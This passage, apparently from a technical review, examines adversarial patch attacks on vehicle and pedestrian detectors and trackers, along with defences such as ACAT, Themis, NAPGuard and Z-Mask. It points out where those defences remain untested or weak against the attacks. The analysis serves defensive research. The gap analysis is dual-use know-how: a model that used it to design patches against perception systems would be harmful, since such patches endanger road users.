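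The evidence from physical tests is much more limited. Pedestrians carried patches printed on boards 50 centimetres wide, and Long and colleagues describe examples instead of giving success rates. In one, the tracker changed a person's identity within 30 frames. In another, it gave a stationary patch the identity of someone who walked behind it. The patches worked only from 0.8 to 4.1 metres away, and those with reported angles worked only within 15 or 30 degrees of straight on. A car at 36 km/h would cross that 3.3-metre range in a third of a second. The team left physical driving tests to future work.

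If such a patch worked on the road, it could interfere with defences that rely on tracks. AdROD-II looks for tracked objects that vanish, but when a false box takes over the object's identity, the track continues. PercepGuard needs several boxes from one object, so frequent identity changes would repeatedly make it start over.

### A steady effect and a traceable patch

Suppose the patch in the stop-sign example hides the sign in every frame from 1 to 60. The detector's output is then consistent, since no box vanishes, no track contradicts its label, and a vote across frames is unanimous. The patch is still in the image, though, so ACAT can follow it if it keeps activating much the same channels, and Themis can follow it if the optical flow is accurate. Once either method has a mask, it doesn't need the detector's output to change.

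A defence that carries a mask forward therefore has a possible answer to steady attacks that voting lacks. But none of these attacks has been tried against one:

| Attack | Setting | Defences in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on the four-frame detector | Digital | Training on attacked images |
| Adversarial traffic cone | Digital | None |
| Patches on vision-language models | Simulated | None |
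| Camouflage on a car | Digital | None |
| AdvSerial | Digital, simulated and physical | NAPGuard, and Sparse4D-v3's use of earlier frames |
| PapMOT | Digital and physical | None |

The closest evidence comes from Themis's adaptive test, the attacks on optical flow and ACAT's weakened-activation patches. None of these combined a lasting effect on the detector with an attempt to escape a moving mask.

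ACAT and Themis also have to find a patch before they can carry its mask forward. NAPGuard, the patch-detecting network from the comparison of eleven defences, flagged T-SEA's pattern in 378 of 525 photographs but AdvSerial's in only one. If either defence relied on a search as weak as NAPGuard's was against AdvSerial, it would almost never have a mask to carry forward.

Z-Mask searches for over-activation instead and might do better. Inside one detector, AdvSerial produced somewhat weaker values than three other patterns, with an average strength of 3.21 compared with 3.42 to 3.63. But Huang and colleagues give no figure for ordinary clothes, so it isn't clear whether AdvSerial would still stand out from them.

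Even an accurate mask may not let the detector find the hidden object. The patch on the stop sign leaves most of the sign visible, but AdvSerial covers about 85% of the body, so masking it would leave the detector little more than a head and hands. Masking the camouflaged car would make the detector miss the car entirely instead of putting it in the wrong place. For attacks like these, treating the masked area as an obstacle of unknown type would be safer than running the detector on what is left.

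If a detector has a memory, the defence has to mask the patch in every frame that enters it. ACAT leaves one frame unmasked at each reset. In a single-frame detector, the resulting error lasts only for that frame, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested a detector that uses four images half a second apart. In a detector like that, an unmasked frame that entered the sequence would continue to influence the output for another 1.5 seconds.
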